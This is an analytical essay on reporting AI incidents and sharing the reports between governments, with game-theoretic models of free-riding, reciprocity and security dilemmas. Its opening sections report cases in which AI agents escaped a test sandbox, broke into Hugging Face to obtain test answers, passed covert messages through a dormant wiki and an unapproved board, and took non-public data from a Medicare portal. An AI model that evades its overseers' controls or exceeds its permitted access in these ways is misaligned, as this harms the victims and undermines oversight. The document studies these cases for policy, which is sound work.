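# Why governments would share AI incident reports with each other: reciprocity, free-riding and security dilemmas

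## What governments would share and what it could cost them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to serious harm, or escapes the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals already have systems for reporting such events, so that others can avoid repeating them. Reporting rules for AI are newer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Several US states have since passed their own.

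These mandates bring information to one government. Governments are now starting to propose sharing incident reports with each other, which would create an incident pool, a body of reports that several governments contribute to and draw from. Each government would gain from the others' reports, but its own may reveal what the country's AI can do, embarrass the companies that built it or help a rival. Whether governments would report anyway depends on how these gains and losses compare, and on what each expects the others to do.

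### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use, disclosed that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little human direction) had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and put the models in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

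The event was larger than it first looked. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that OpenAI let the investigators examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May, and that they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or its own inquiry had worked.

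### How a report reaches a government

A government can share only what it knows, and it usually learns about an AI incident from the company responsible. The company has to notice the event, decide that it is reportable and describe it well enough to be useful. Officials then have to read the report and pass it to someone who deals with foreign governments. Information can be lost at any of these steps, as happened in 2026.

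SB 53, a law in OpenAI's home state, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to capture every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

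Under Arnold and Llerena's reading of the statute, a breach on this scale could fall outside it. The law lists four kinds of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards, and the breach injured nobody. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and thereby demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents arguably did deceive OpenAI, and the test arguably was not designed to provoke that, but a break-in with limited financial damage is weak evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to supply the facts needed to judge that risk, yet the law requires the judgement before an incident becomes reportable.

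New York and Illinois have laws with essentially the same definition that take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no breakout had clearly met that definition by the end of November, and that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. So the US federal government, which would have to share reports with other countries, has no firm legal right to reports of breakouts at its own leading companies. California, however, requires developers to send its emergency services office, Cal OES, regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. But some state laws restrict what officials may pass on from such assessments, a restriction that Arnold and Llerena find hard to justify.

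The European Commission learned more. According to a news report carried by the exchange operator Euronext, EU officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models had broken into three companies during tests, had both informed the Commission before going public. OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient, Fischer and Presta write. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, asking among other things whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. It was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If another government had asked in the autumn which European organisations the agents had reached, the Commission might not have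 had a complete answer.

Lawyers disagree on whether OpenAI had to report the breach to the EU. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that the breach qualified but that future incidents may not. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, because the breach caused no deaths, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count is not binding. Another reason for doubt is that the duty covers models on the market, while OpenAI attributes the breach chiefly to a model it never released.

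*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI, sets out these weaknesses. Kara points out that although several jurisdictions had reporting rules in force, the public heard of the recent breakouts from outside researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents had breached and the AI firms' own disclosures. The brief recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on which data developers must preserve. It proposes a pilot of safe harbour arrangements, which shield a company that reports early and candidly. Developers would have to plan their fixes, someone would check that they carried them out, and the lessons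 would be shared with the rest of the industry. These measures concern what a single government finds out, so they would give governments more to share but do not address whether governments would want to share it.

Companies also miss some incidents. OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, leaving about 18,000 posts and using it to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had raised the alarm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

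Delays can also hold up warnings between governments, and the Australian government has documented one case unusually well. On 19 June an OpenAI agent instructed to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of its agents' activity. On 10 September OpenAI emailed the public tips address of Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. Staff there saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on correspondence that the government tabled in parliament, reports that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. That was three months after the breach, and any warning to another country could have started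 only then.

### What a full report would contain

US state laws require incident reports to include little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list the questions outsiders would need answered about the Hugging Face breach, several of them taken from the researcher Stephen Casper. The table groups those questions and adds one about which systems the agents entered. For each, it lists the people abroad who could act on the answer and what the answer would expose.

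| Part of the report | Who abroad could use it | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems the agents entered, and whether harm continues | Governments of the countries where those systems or their users are | The victims' weaknesses |
| How secure the sandbox was, and which flaws let the agents out | Cybersecurity agencies, and anyone running the same software | Flaws that an attacker could use before owners repair them |
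| Which models took part, with which safeguards switched off | AI safety institutes estimating what similar models can do | The ability of unreleased models |
| The prompts and incentives the agents had | Developers and evaluators running similar tests | The company's training and testing methods |
| How and when the company detected and stopped the agents | Regulators and incident response teams | Gaps in monitoring |
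| Earlier warning signs | Governments deciding what companies must report | Evidence of fault, useful in lawsuits and fines |
| Repairs, and plans to resume testing | Regulators in other markets where the company operates | Commercial plans |

The most useful entries tend to be the most sensitive. A foreign cybersecurity agency can do little with a report that AI agents escaped from a sandbox unless the report also describes the flaw that let them out, and an attacker could use that description too.

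### What governments stand to gain

Early warning is the clearest benefit of sharing, though the Australian case suggests that reports must be detailed to provide it. By late July it was public knowledge that OpenAI's agents had attacked an outside company. But according to the tabled correspondence, Services Australia started looking for the June intrusion because of an email describing the particular weakness in its own server. If governments had pooled only summaries, Australia would have learned roughly what the newspapers reported.

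Pooling reports can also reveal patterns that no single country sees. By the end of November the known cases included Hugging Face, the Australian portal, the German wiki, the three companies that Claude entered and three more that Google's Gemini hacked during an outside laboratory's test. Each government might take its own case for a fluke, but together the reports would show how often agents break out and under which test conditions. Wei and Heim give a modest example from aviation of what additional reporters contribute, though nobody has a comparable figure for AI. A study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife estimated that the US aviation regulator's systems captured 91 per cent of them. Most reports came through one central system, while air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the total and added detail to a further 7 per cent.

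Sharing would also reduce the number of failures that cross borders. An AI agent running in California can exploit a software flaw on a server in Canberra, and the same flaw may exist in fifty other countries. Once one government knows of the flaw, telling the others costs little money and lets them fix it. Arnold and Llerena make this argument for sharing between the United States and its close allies, and they note that the AI Act already allows the EU to share such information with non-EU countries under confidentiality agreements.

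### What reporting could cost

An incident report reveals how capable a country's AI is. The Hugging Face breach showed that an unreleased American model could escape confinement by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and a foreign intelligence service would treat that as a measure of American capability. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between the models companies use internally and those they sell to widen. If they are right, reports on internal accidents will reveal more about a country's actual capability than any product on the market.

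Reporting also embarrasses domestic firms and can cost them money. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents, and both may now face formal proceedings with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (*Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), but they can still be fined. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom work both for learning from incidents and for punishing them, because the prospect of a fine deters people from reporting. A government that shares a report on its own company also exposes that company to foreign regulators and customers. The reporting penalty is the loss a state suffers because it reported, whether through trade barriers, lost sales or blame. The European cases are weak evidence of its size. The Commission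 is asking about the breaches themselves, which were public anyway, so the cases do not show that the firms would have lost less by staying silent.

The third drawback is that sharing reports can directly help rivals. An account of how agents evaded a company's monitoring is useful to anyone who wants to do the same, and an account of which fixes worked saves a competitor the expense of finding out. This drawback, like the others, is smaller when the information is already public. After OpenAI and METR had released their findings, a government could have shared them abroad and lost almost nothing, but sharing details the company had withheld could still help rivals.

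### Pools, reciprocity and rivalry

In economics, a public good is something everyone can use whether or not they helped provide it, such as a warning on an open website. A club good is something members share and can keep from outsiders, such as a database that only member governments may read. A pool of incident reports could be either. Both invite free-riding, which means using others' contributions while contributing little or nothing. Two remedies recur in proposals. Conditional access lets a state read the pool only if it contributes or meets other set duties. Tiered reports give different groups of recipients different levels of detail.

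States can also rely on reciprocity, which can be specific or diffuse. In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange items of roughly equal value, each on condition that the other does the same, as when two governments trade one report for another. In diffuse reciprocity, a state contributes without an immediate return because it expects the group to repay it over time. Trading report for report looks difficult for AI, because incidents come irregularly and the companies behind the 2026 breakouts (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) are all American. Most governments would have no laboratory accident to report, though they may have information from the victim's side of one, as Australia did.

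Rivals face a further obstacle, the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, even if neither wants conflict. A government may study a rival's incident reports only to protect its own networks, but it also learns from them where the rival's defences are weak, and the rival cannot check how it intends to use that knowledge. A US–China incident channel would face this problem in a way that an exchange among allies would not.

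By 2020–2021 AI researchers had described incident sharing among companies as a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if everyone shared but each has reason to hold back. Some developers have since tried to solve it by agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others committed to sharing vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with each other, though it is unclear how they use the agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

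No authority can force governments to report incidents to each other in the way a legislature can force companies to report. Governments also have military advantage at stake as well as market share. But they deal with each other over trade and defence for decades, which gives them more ways than companies have to reward a partner that reports and punish one that doesn't. A state also mostly reports on somebody else's failure. The EU's AI Office, for example, holds information about American companies. Passing it to a third country would reveal no European capability and embarrass no European firm, but it could annoy the US government and make the companies less candid next time. The government that knows most about an incident may therefore not be the one that disclosure would harm.

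## Models of a shared pool: free-riding and conditional cooperation

Suppose that N states form an incident pool and that each has one reportable incident per period, say a year. Each report shared with the pool is worth b to every member, including the state that reports, which already knows what happened but gains when others repair the same flaw before it causes trouble on shared networks. The reporting state loses c through staff time, embarrassment and the reporting penalty. Harm from a rival's use of the report is not included in c and calls for a different model. Assume that c is larger than b, so a state loses more by reporting than it gains from its own report, and smaller than Nb, so the group as a whole gains from every report.

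This example has ten states, with b = 1 and c = 4. These numbers and all later ones for this game are illustrative, since nobody has measured b or c for AI incidents. If all ten states report, each gains 10 and loses 4, for a net gain of 6. A state that stays silent while the other nine report gains 9 and loses nothing. If the other nine stay silent, a state gets −3 by reporting and 0 by staying silent. Silence is therefore better by 3, which is c − b, whatever the others do. In a single round no state reports, so each gets 0 instead of the 6 it would get if all reported. Game theorists call this an N-person prisoner's dilemma.

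### Repeated rounds and the chance of getting caught

Governments in a pool would deal with each other year after year, so they could make a state's future access depend on what it does now. Suppose the members permanently expel any state they catch withholding an incident. Let q be the probability that they discover a withheld incident, and let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff. At δ = 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90 per cent of the same gain now.

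A state that withholds one report saves c − b. With probability q it then loses its membership, which is worth Nb − c in every later period, or δ(Nb − c)/(1 − δ) in today's terms. Reporting pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

qδ(Nb − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ c − b

Solving for δ gives the threshold:

δ ≥ (c − b) / ((c − b) + q(Nb − c))

In the example, c − b is 3 and Nb − c is 6. If the members are certain to discover a withheld incident, the threshold is 0.33, so even a short-sighted government reports. The threshold rises to 0.67 if they discover one withheld incident in four, and to 0.83 if they discover one in ten.

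A government that discounts the future by only a few per cent a year can still fall below the threshold of 0.83, because δ also reflects how often incidents happen and the chance that the pool collapses or a new government pulls out. A government that weights next year at 0.9, but has a reportable incident only every three years, weights the next incident at 0.9³, or about 0.73. That is high enough when q is 0.25 but not when q is 0.1.

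The formula multiplies the value of membership by q, the chance of discovery, so halving q weakens the incentive as much as halving what an expelled state loses. Permanent expulsion is already the harshest penalty the pool can impose, so members cannot make up for poor detection with a harsher one unless they use something from outside the pool, such as trade sanctions.

Detection is also the harder of the two to arrange. The game gives each state exactly one incident per period to keep the arithmetic simple. If members knew that, a missing report would prove withholding. In practice, a state that withholds a report looks the same as one that had no incident. Outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki after two months, and they might easily have missed them. A state can also send a report that leaves out the flaw an agent exploited, and its partners would find that harder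 to notice than a missing report.

A known end date can also undermine cooperation. Nobody has a reason to report in the last round, so nobody can threaten to punish withholding in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. That would count against a fixed-term pilot scheme. However, Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in International Relations*, notes that this result requires perfect information, and that a little uncertainty can make it rational to return cooperation for cooperation even in a game with a fixed end.

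### Who is withholding?

Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, study nearly the same game among companies that share information about security breaches. Each firm either discloses everything or conceals at least some of what it knows. In their simplest example, a firm gains G from every other firm that discloses and loses L if it discloses, which is the game above with G = b and L = c − b. The losses include a falling share price, departing customers, the hours spent writing reports, and the advantage a competitor gains. As above, no firm discloses in a single round. Earlier authors had reached the same result and proposed audits, fines or rewards. Naghizadeh and Liu ask whether repeating the game could get firms to disclose instead.

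They pay particular attention to mistakes. An observer detects concealment with probability α and wrongly accuses an honest firm with probability ε, for example because the observer finds a breach that the firm itself missed. Governments could often make the same kind of false accusation. Services Australia learned in September of an intrusion that happened in June, and the US government has no firm legal right to be told about breakouts at its own companies, so either could report everything it knew and still appear to be withholding information.

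Permanent expulsion works badly under these conditions. Suppose that members of the ten-state pool discover one withheld incident in ten, that an honest state runs a 5 per cent risk of wrongful expulsion in each period, and that the rest of the membership stays fixed. The threshold then rises from 0.83 to 0.95, because membership is worth less to a state that may lose it by accident and because honesty does less to protect it.

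Naghizadeh and Liu show that less drastic penalties can work. In one version of their model, an independent monitor, such as a public body or a research group, publishes a rating of every firm after each round. They prove that sufficiently patient firms can sustain almost full disclosure by acting on these ratings alone, even though the ratings are sometimes wrong. In their two-firm example, when the monitor clears one firm and flags the other, the firms move to a pattern of play that helps the cleared firm as much as it hurts the flagged one. The firms never punish both at once, which would waste the gains from sharing.

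The shift simplifies to L/(α − ε), in units that adjust for patience. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of concealment and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest firms, the shift is about 1.2 times L. With rates of 60 and 30 per cent, it is 3.3 times L. Only the gap between the rates matters, so firms would have no reason to disclose if the monitor flagged honest and dishonest firms equally often.

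The other version has no monitor. Each firm forms its own impression of the others and announces it to the group. The firms use these announcements to reward and punish each other, but no firm's announcement affects its own payoff, so none gains by lying. The scheme needs at least three members. Two governments that reported only to each other would need a third party to rate them both, because otherwise each would be the only one rating the other.

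These proofs show that sharing is possible among patient players, but they don't predict that it will happen. Universal silence is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the proofs give no reason to expect the better outcome instead. Naghizadeh and Liu also leave open how patient the firms must be and how that depends on the monitor's accuracy, and in their model monitoring costs nothing. Their proof for the public monitor needs only that α and ε differ, but they assume that observers catch concealment more often than not, which looks generous for AI. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach came closest to acting as such a monitor, and OpenAI let them see 18 days of activity.

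### Shutting a state out

The threat of expulsion works only if members can keep the reports from an expelled state. Excluding non-contributors turns the pool from a public good into a club good, which changes how much members lose by punishing them.

Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, model states that contribute repeatedly to a public good. When nobody can be kept from using the good, the only way to punish a state that stops contributing is to stop producing it for everyone. In the ten-state pool, if one state withholds its reports, the nine loyal members can carry on without them and get 5 each per period. They can also halt the pool for one period and then return to full cooperation, which gives each of them 0 in that period and 6 in every later one. Halting is worth it only if δ is at least 5/6 (0.83), or 25/26 (0.96) in a pool of thirty states. The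 larger the pool, the less one state's reports matter to the rest, and the less believable their threat to stop sharing because of one withholder. Stone and colleagues find a similar pattern among states of unequal size. The threat to halt production can work against a large contributor, but a small one can drop out and free-ride because the others will prefer to continue without it.

Expulsion hurts the loyal members less, because they lose only the expelled state's report, worth 1 to each of them per period. That loss still gives them a reason to forgive, and repeated expulsions would shrink the pool. Each member's net gain would be only 1 per period with five members left, and zero with four.

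Exclusion can fail because information leaks. Members pass warnings to allies outside the pool, companies publish their own accounts, and software vendors that fix a flaw send the update to customers everywhere. Suppose an expelled state still obtains half the value of the nine remaining reports. It then receives 4.5 per period without reporting anything, so expulsion leaves it only 1.5 worse off, compared with 6 if nothing leaked. If two-thirds of the value leaks, it loses nothing by being expelled, and no amount of patience makes reporting worthwhile. The table compares the thresholds.

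| Chance that members discover a withheld incident | Closed pool, no wrongful expulsions | Closed pool, 5% risk of wrongful expulsion per period | Half the value leaks, no wrongful expulsions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

*Minimum weight on the future (δ) at which reporting pays, for N = 10, b = 1 and c = 4 (illustrative).*

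Members may also have good reason not to enforce an exclusion. If an expelled state leaves a known flaw open, an AI agent can use that state's servers to attack everyone else, so refusing to warn that state endangers the members too. Stone and colleagues treat exclusion as always possible, but harder for some goods than for others. Governments can withhold trade privileges fairly easily, while keeping a country from enjoying a stable climate is so difficult that they may as well treat it as impossible. An incident pool would contain material of both kinds. Members could plausibly keep an outsider from reading a detailed analysis of how agents escape their sandboxes, but a threat to withhold an urgent warning about widely used software would be much less credible.

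### Exchanging report for report

Governments could avoid some of these problems by dealing in pairs and relying on specific reciprocity. Keohane took the idea partly from the sociologist Peter Blau's account of economic exchange, in which the parties specify the benefits precisely and need no trust. Specific reciprocity appeals to governments that distrust each other because if one side stops sharing reports, the other stops too and has lost very little.

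Agreeing on what counts as equivalent is difficult because governments tend to rate their own concessions highly and incident reports have no market price. One side might think it had shared something as valuable as a full account of the Hugging Face breach, while the other thought it had received a press release. If each then retaliates for what it regards as a poor return, they can enter a cycle of retaliation.

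Reciprocity also gives governments a reason to wait. Keohane quotes the head of the world trade body of the 1980s, who conceded that a country might gain by postponing its own tariff cuts if that led others to make theirs sooner. A government could likewise withhold a report until it got one in return. Delaying a tariff cut means losing some trade, but an incident report loses much of its value as a warning within days or weeks.

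Sharing also becomes harder to organize as more states take part. Ten states would need 45 bilateral arrangements for each pair to have its own. If they used the threat of retaliation to discipline a larger group, they would face what Keohane and the political scientist Robert Axelrod call the sanctioning problem. Punishing a defector burdens the state that does it but benefits every member, so states can free-ride on punishment just as they can on reporting.

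Keohane argues that under diffuse reciprocity, norms of obligation matter more, and a state's cooperation depends on the group continuing to function rather than on what any one partner does. This suits irregular events like AI incidents, but it exposes generous states to exploitation. Keohane concludes that neither kind of reciprocity is perfect, and he interprets some trade institutions as attempts to combine the advantages of both. A pool that expels states that withhold reports also combines them, because each state benefits from the whole group's reports but keeps its access only if it shares its own. Laboratory experiments can test whether people contribute on such terms.

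### States with many incidents and states with none

The game so far has treated all states as alike. Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) is the classic treatment of unequal contributors. It set out to explain why the larger members of NATO spent a larger share of their income on defence than most of the smaller ones. Its example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, and any defence either one buys protects both equally. Big Atlantis has more to protect, so it would buy more if each were alone. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis already buys more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis has no reason to add anything and Big Atlantis pays for all of it. The imbalance is smaller, but in the same direction, if each country's willingness to pay depends on how much it has already spent.

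Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that an alliance will provide less than its members would jointly want, and that the large members will bear more than their proportional share. Olson (2008), in *Collective Action*, calls this unequal burden the "exploitation of the great by the small". The NATO figures for 1964 fit this pattern fairly well. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5, Belgium 3.7 and Luxembourg 1.7, although Portugal, one of the smallest economies, spent 7.7. Olson and Zeckhauser allow for an exception in times of great danger. Britain, for example, did not cut back its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as the United States mobilised.

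If an incident pool worked like NATO, a large state might keep it going alone. Suppose one of the ten states gained 5 from each report, including its own, and lost 4 by filing one. It would report whatever the others did, and they could read its reports without filing any. But a country that wants more defence can buy more, while a state can supply reports only if it has incidents. The state with the most frontier AI developers has the most to report and, for the same reason, the least to learn from other states' laboratories.

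Suppose ten incidents happen each period, eight in one state, one each in two others and none in the remaining seven, with b = 1 and c = 4 as before. If everyone reports, every state receives 10. The seven states without incidents keep all 10, the two with one incident lose 4 by reporting and keep 6, and the state with eight loses 32 and ends up with −22. That state would be better off with no pool, however patient it is. In general, a state that supplies m of the pool's M reports gains Mb − mc, so it will stay only while its share of the reports, m/M, is no larger than b/c, which is a quarter here. Nobody has counted reportable incidents by country, but the companies behind the 2026 breakouts were all American.

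Expulsion is useless against such a state. If it were expelled, the pool would hold only two reports, and the two states supplying them would each gain 2 and lose 4, so they would stop contributing too. The threat also doesn't work on the seven states without incidents, since they have no reports to withhold, though the leading state may see little difference between them and free-riders.

The other nine states together gain 82, so they could compensate the leading state for its loss of 22 and still be 60 better off. The compensation would have to be something other than incident reports.

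The example may also overstate the leading state's loss. Sharing a report does little harm to the sender once companies and researchers have published most of the facts, and the leading state would break even at a cost of 1.25 per report. Other countries can also report incidents that harmed them. The US government might learn from Australia or the European Union about failures that its own companies had not disclosed to it, and such a report could be worth much more to it than an account of an accident at a foreign laboratory. So we can be less sure that the United States would receive the least than that it would supply the most.

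The model of Stone and colleagues suggests that a dominant state would prefer larger contributions from fewer states. The leading state chooses how much to demand from each contributor, and it loses the smallest contributors if it demands more. In simulations with many small states, making the leader larger raised its demand by about 60 per cent and reduced the contributors' share of the other states' combined size from 44 to 32 per cent. Applied to AI incidents, this would mean that the United States would rather exchange detailed reports with a few capable allies than join a broad pool of summaries. The inference is loose, because the leader in the model differs from other states in its size, not in how many accidents it has.

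### Agreeing on the terms

States that differ this much will want different rules. A country with few incidents gains from rules that define incidents broadly, cover near misses and require full technical detail, while a country with many has reason to want a narrow definition and a promise that foreign regulators won't fine its companies based on what it shares. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that theorists had neglected the bargaining stage, in which states settle which agreement to adopt. Enforcement comes after it, and patience affects the two stages in opposite ways.

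In the enforcement stage, Fearon has two states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cheating goes unanswered for a period Δ, the time it takes to detect and respond to it. If r is the annual discount rate, an agreement holds only when r multiplied by Δ stays below a limit. That limit is higher when states would lose more if cooperation ended, and lower when they gain more by cheating. Agreements are easier to sustain when states are patient, as in the contribution game, and when they detect and respond to cheating quickly. Doubling Δ has the same effect as doubling r. The limit is also lower for lopsided agreements, because the state that gains less from the agreement has less to lose by cheating.

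In the bargaining stage, two agreements are available, both better than nothing, but each state prefers a different one and waits for the other to give in. Patient governments hold out longer because they mind the delay less and care more about getting the better terms, which they expect to live with for a long time. In one of Fearon's examples, each state's preferred deal is worth 20 per cent more to it than the other deal, and governments discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The slowest equilibrium then takes a year on average to produce an agreement. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, his formula gives two years.

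Fearon supports the argument with cases from trade and arms control. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to sign a deal ran out. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, advised against giving up American bargaining power for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not sustain the arms race indefinitely. Territorial disputes, where any settlement is likely to last, often drag on for decades, while central banks quickly agree to short-lived interventions in currency markets.

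This evidence is suggestive at best, for reasons Fearon acknowledges. He could not measure how governments discount the future, so he used the expected life of an agreement as a rough substitute. The theory's predictions also become ambiguous when states can offer compromises between the two deals, and some models then predict immediate agreement. States could compromise on many aspects of incident reporting, such as how much detail a report must contain.

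Fearon also argues that governments have no reason to bargain hard if they expect to be unable to detect cheating, because no agreement would hold anyway. They may sign something vague or not negotiate at all. Case studies of serious negotiations find few worries about cheating partly because those worries kept other negotiations from becoming serious. If governments easily agree to a loosely worded promise to share AI incident reports, that could be a sign that none of them expects to be able to check compliance.

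When more than two states negotiate, one that holds out risks seeing the others sign without it. In the talks on Europe's single market in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of going ahead alone whenever negotiations with Britain stalled. Fearon expects this risk to shorten stand-offs, at least for states that are not essential to the agreement. Most countries could not delay an incident pool for long, but the United States could, because there might be little to share without American reports.

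## Models of disclosure between rivals

In the contribution game, sharing a report leaves a government worse off by a fixed amount, which enough reports from others can make up for. The game doesn't model what a rival might do with the information. A rival that learns how a country's AI agents evaded their monitors keeps that knowledge even if it sends back an equally frank report, and expelling it from the pool afterwards doesn't undo the damage. A government can therefore have good reason to withhold a report even when every other state reciprocates.

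### Choosing how much to reveal

Governments can also choose how much to disclose. Suppose a government can describe a breakout at three levels of detail. At the lowest, it says that AI agents escaped from a sandbox and what kinds of system they attacked. At the middle level, it adds the software flaw that let them out. At the highest, it also explains how they evaded the company's monitoring and what the unreleased model can do.

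The report is worth 3, 6 or 7 to its author at these levels, because other states make repairs and send reports in return. It also adds 0.5, 2 or 9 to a rival's ability to attack or outcompete the author. The author multiplies this gain by a weight w, which reflects how much the gain worries the author, and subtracts the result from the report's value. All these numbers are invented.

| Detail | Value to the author | Rival's gain | Net value, w = 0.1 | Net value, w = 1 | Net value, w = 3 |
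|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 0.5 | 2.95 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 | 5.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Full | 7 | 9 | 6.1 | −2 | −20 |

The author does best to share full detail only if the weight w is below 1/7. It does best to share medium detail when w is 1, low detail when w is 3, and nothing once w exceeds 6.

The values of 3, 6 and 7 already include what the report's author gets from partners in return. More generous partners would raise these values, but at w = 3 the author would prefer a full report to a low-detail one only if the full report's value rose from 7 to more than 28.5.

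One distrusted member can also reduce the detail that every member of a pool receives. If all members read the same report, a government that gives one of them a weight of 3 will include little detail, even if it would have told a close ally (w = 0.1) everything. This is the main argument for tiered reports, which give allies a more detailed version and work only if allies don't pass it on.

### Why a harmless state might still be a threat

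The weight w can be high even if neither country wants a conflict. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Reassurances about British intentions didn't help much, because leaders can't bind their successors.

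According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defending is easier, a state can make itself much safer while making others only slightly less safe. The other is whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself without threatening others.

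The two variables give four situations. The most dangerous is one in which attack has the advantage and looks the same as defence, so peaceful states have to behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close to this, largely because its leaders believed that attack had the advantage. If attack has the advantage but looks different from defence, aggression remains possible but states get some warning. Jervis thinks most of history fits a third situation, in which defence has the advantage but looks the same as attack, and peaceful states can usually find compatible policies. States are safest when defence has the advantage and looks different from attack.

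Whether an incident report helps attackers or defenders more depends mostly on how quickly people can fix the flaw it describes. The description is of little use to attackers once most users have installed the vendor's update, but it could help them for a long time if the flaw is in hospital or power-grid equipment that takes years to replace.

A government would ask for the same report whether it meant to improve its own monitoring or to exploit a rival's, so its purpose is hard to tell. Even a purely protective use can worry the government that shared the report. Jervis cites a German foreign minister who expected in 1936 that once Germany fortified its border with France, the countries of central Europe would rethink their policies because France could no longer come to their aid. Similarly, a state that uses foreign incident reports to secure its own networks has less to fear from retaliation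 if it attacks another state's.

A list of signs that a network is under attack mainly helps defenders, while working code that exploits a flaw is useful to both attackers and defenders. Governments could therefore share such lists much more freely than the code.

Jervis also argues that fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain took a relaxed view of disturbances in Europe because the sea protected it, whereas Austria, surrounded by strong powers, tried to control events in neighbouring states. Countries that can repair their systems quickly should likewise find it easier to report first.

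Splitting a large exchange into small ones also limits the danger, because each side can check the other's behaviour before it risks more. In the example, an author with w = 3 loses 1.5 if a rival takes a low-detail report and gives nothing back, but 27 if the rival takes a full report. Some information can't be split up, though, because a single report that explains how to defeat a company's monitoring may give away most of what there is to know.

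### Why rivals might not believe each other

If a government decides to report anyway, its rival still has to believe the report. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states fail to share information when doing so could prevent a war. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can fight for all of it at a cost of $20 to each side. With even odds, each expects $30 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is sure it would win, each expects $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

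If two rival states each expect to win a war against the other, they can't both be right, so they could find a deal by comparing what they know about their forces. Fearon argues that they often don't because each wants better terms for itself. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide its strength and plans because revealing them would make it vulnerable.

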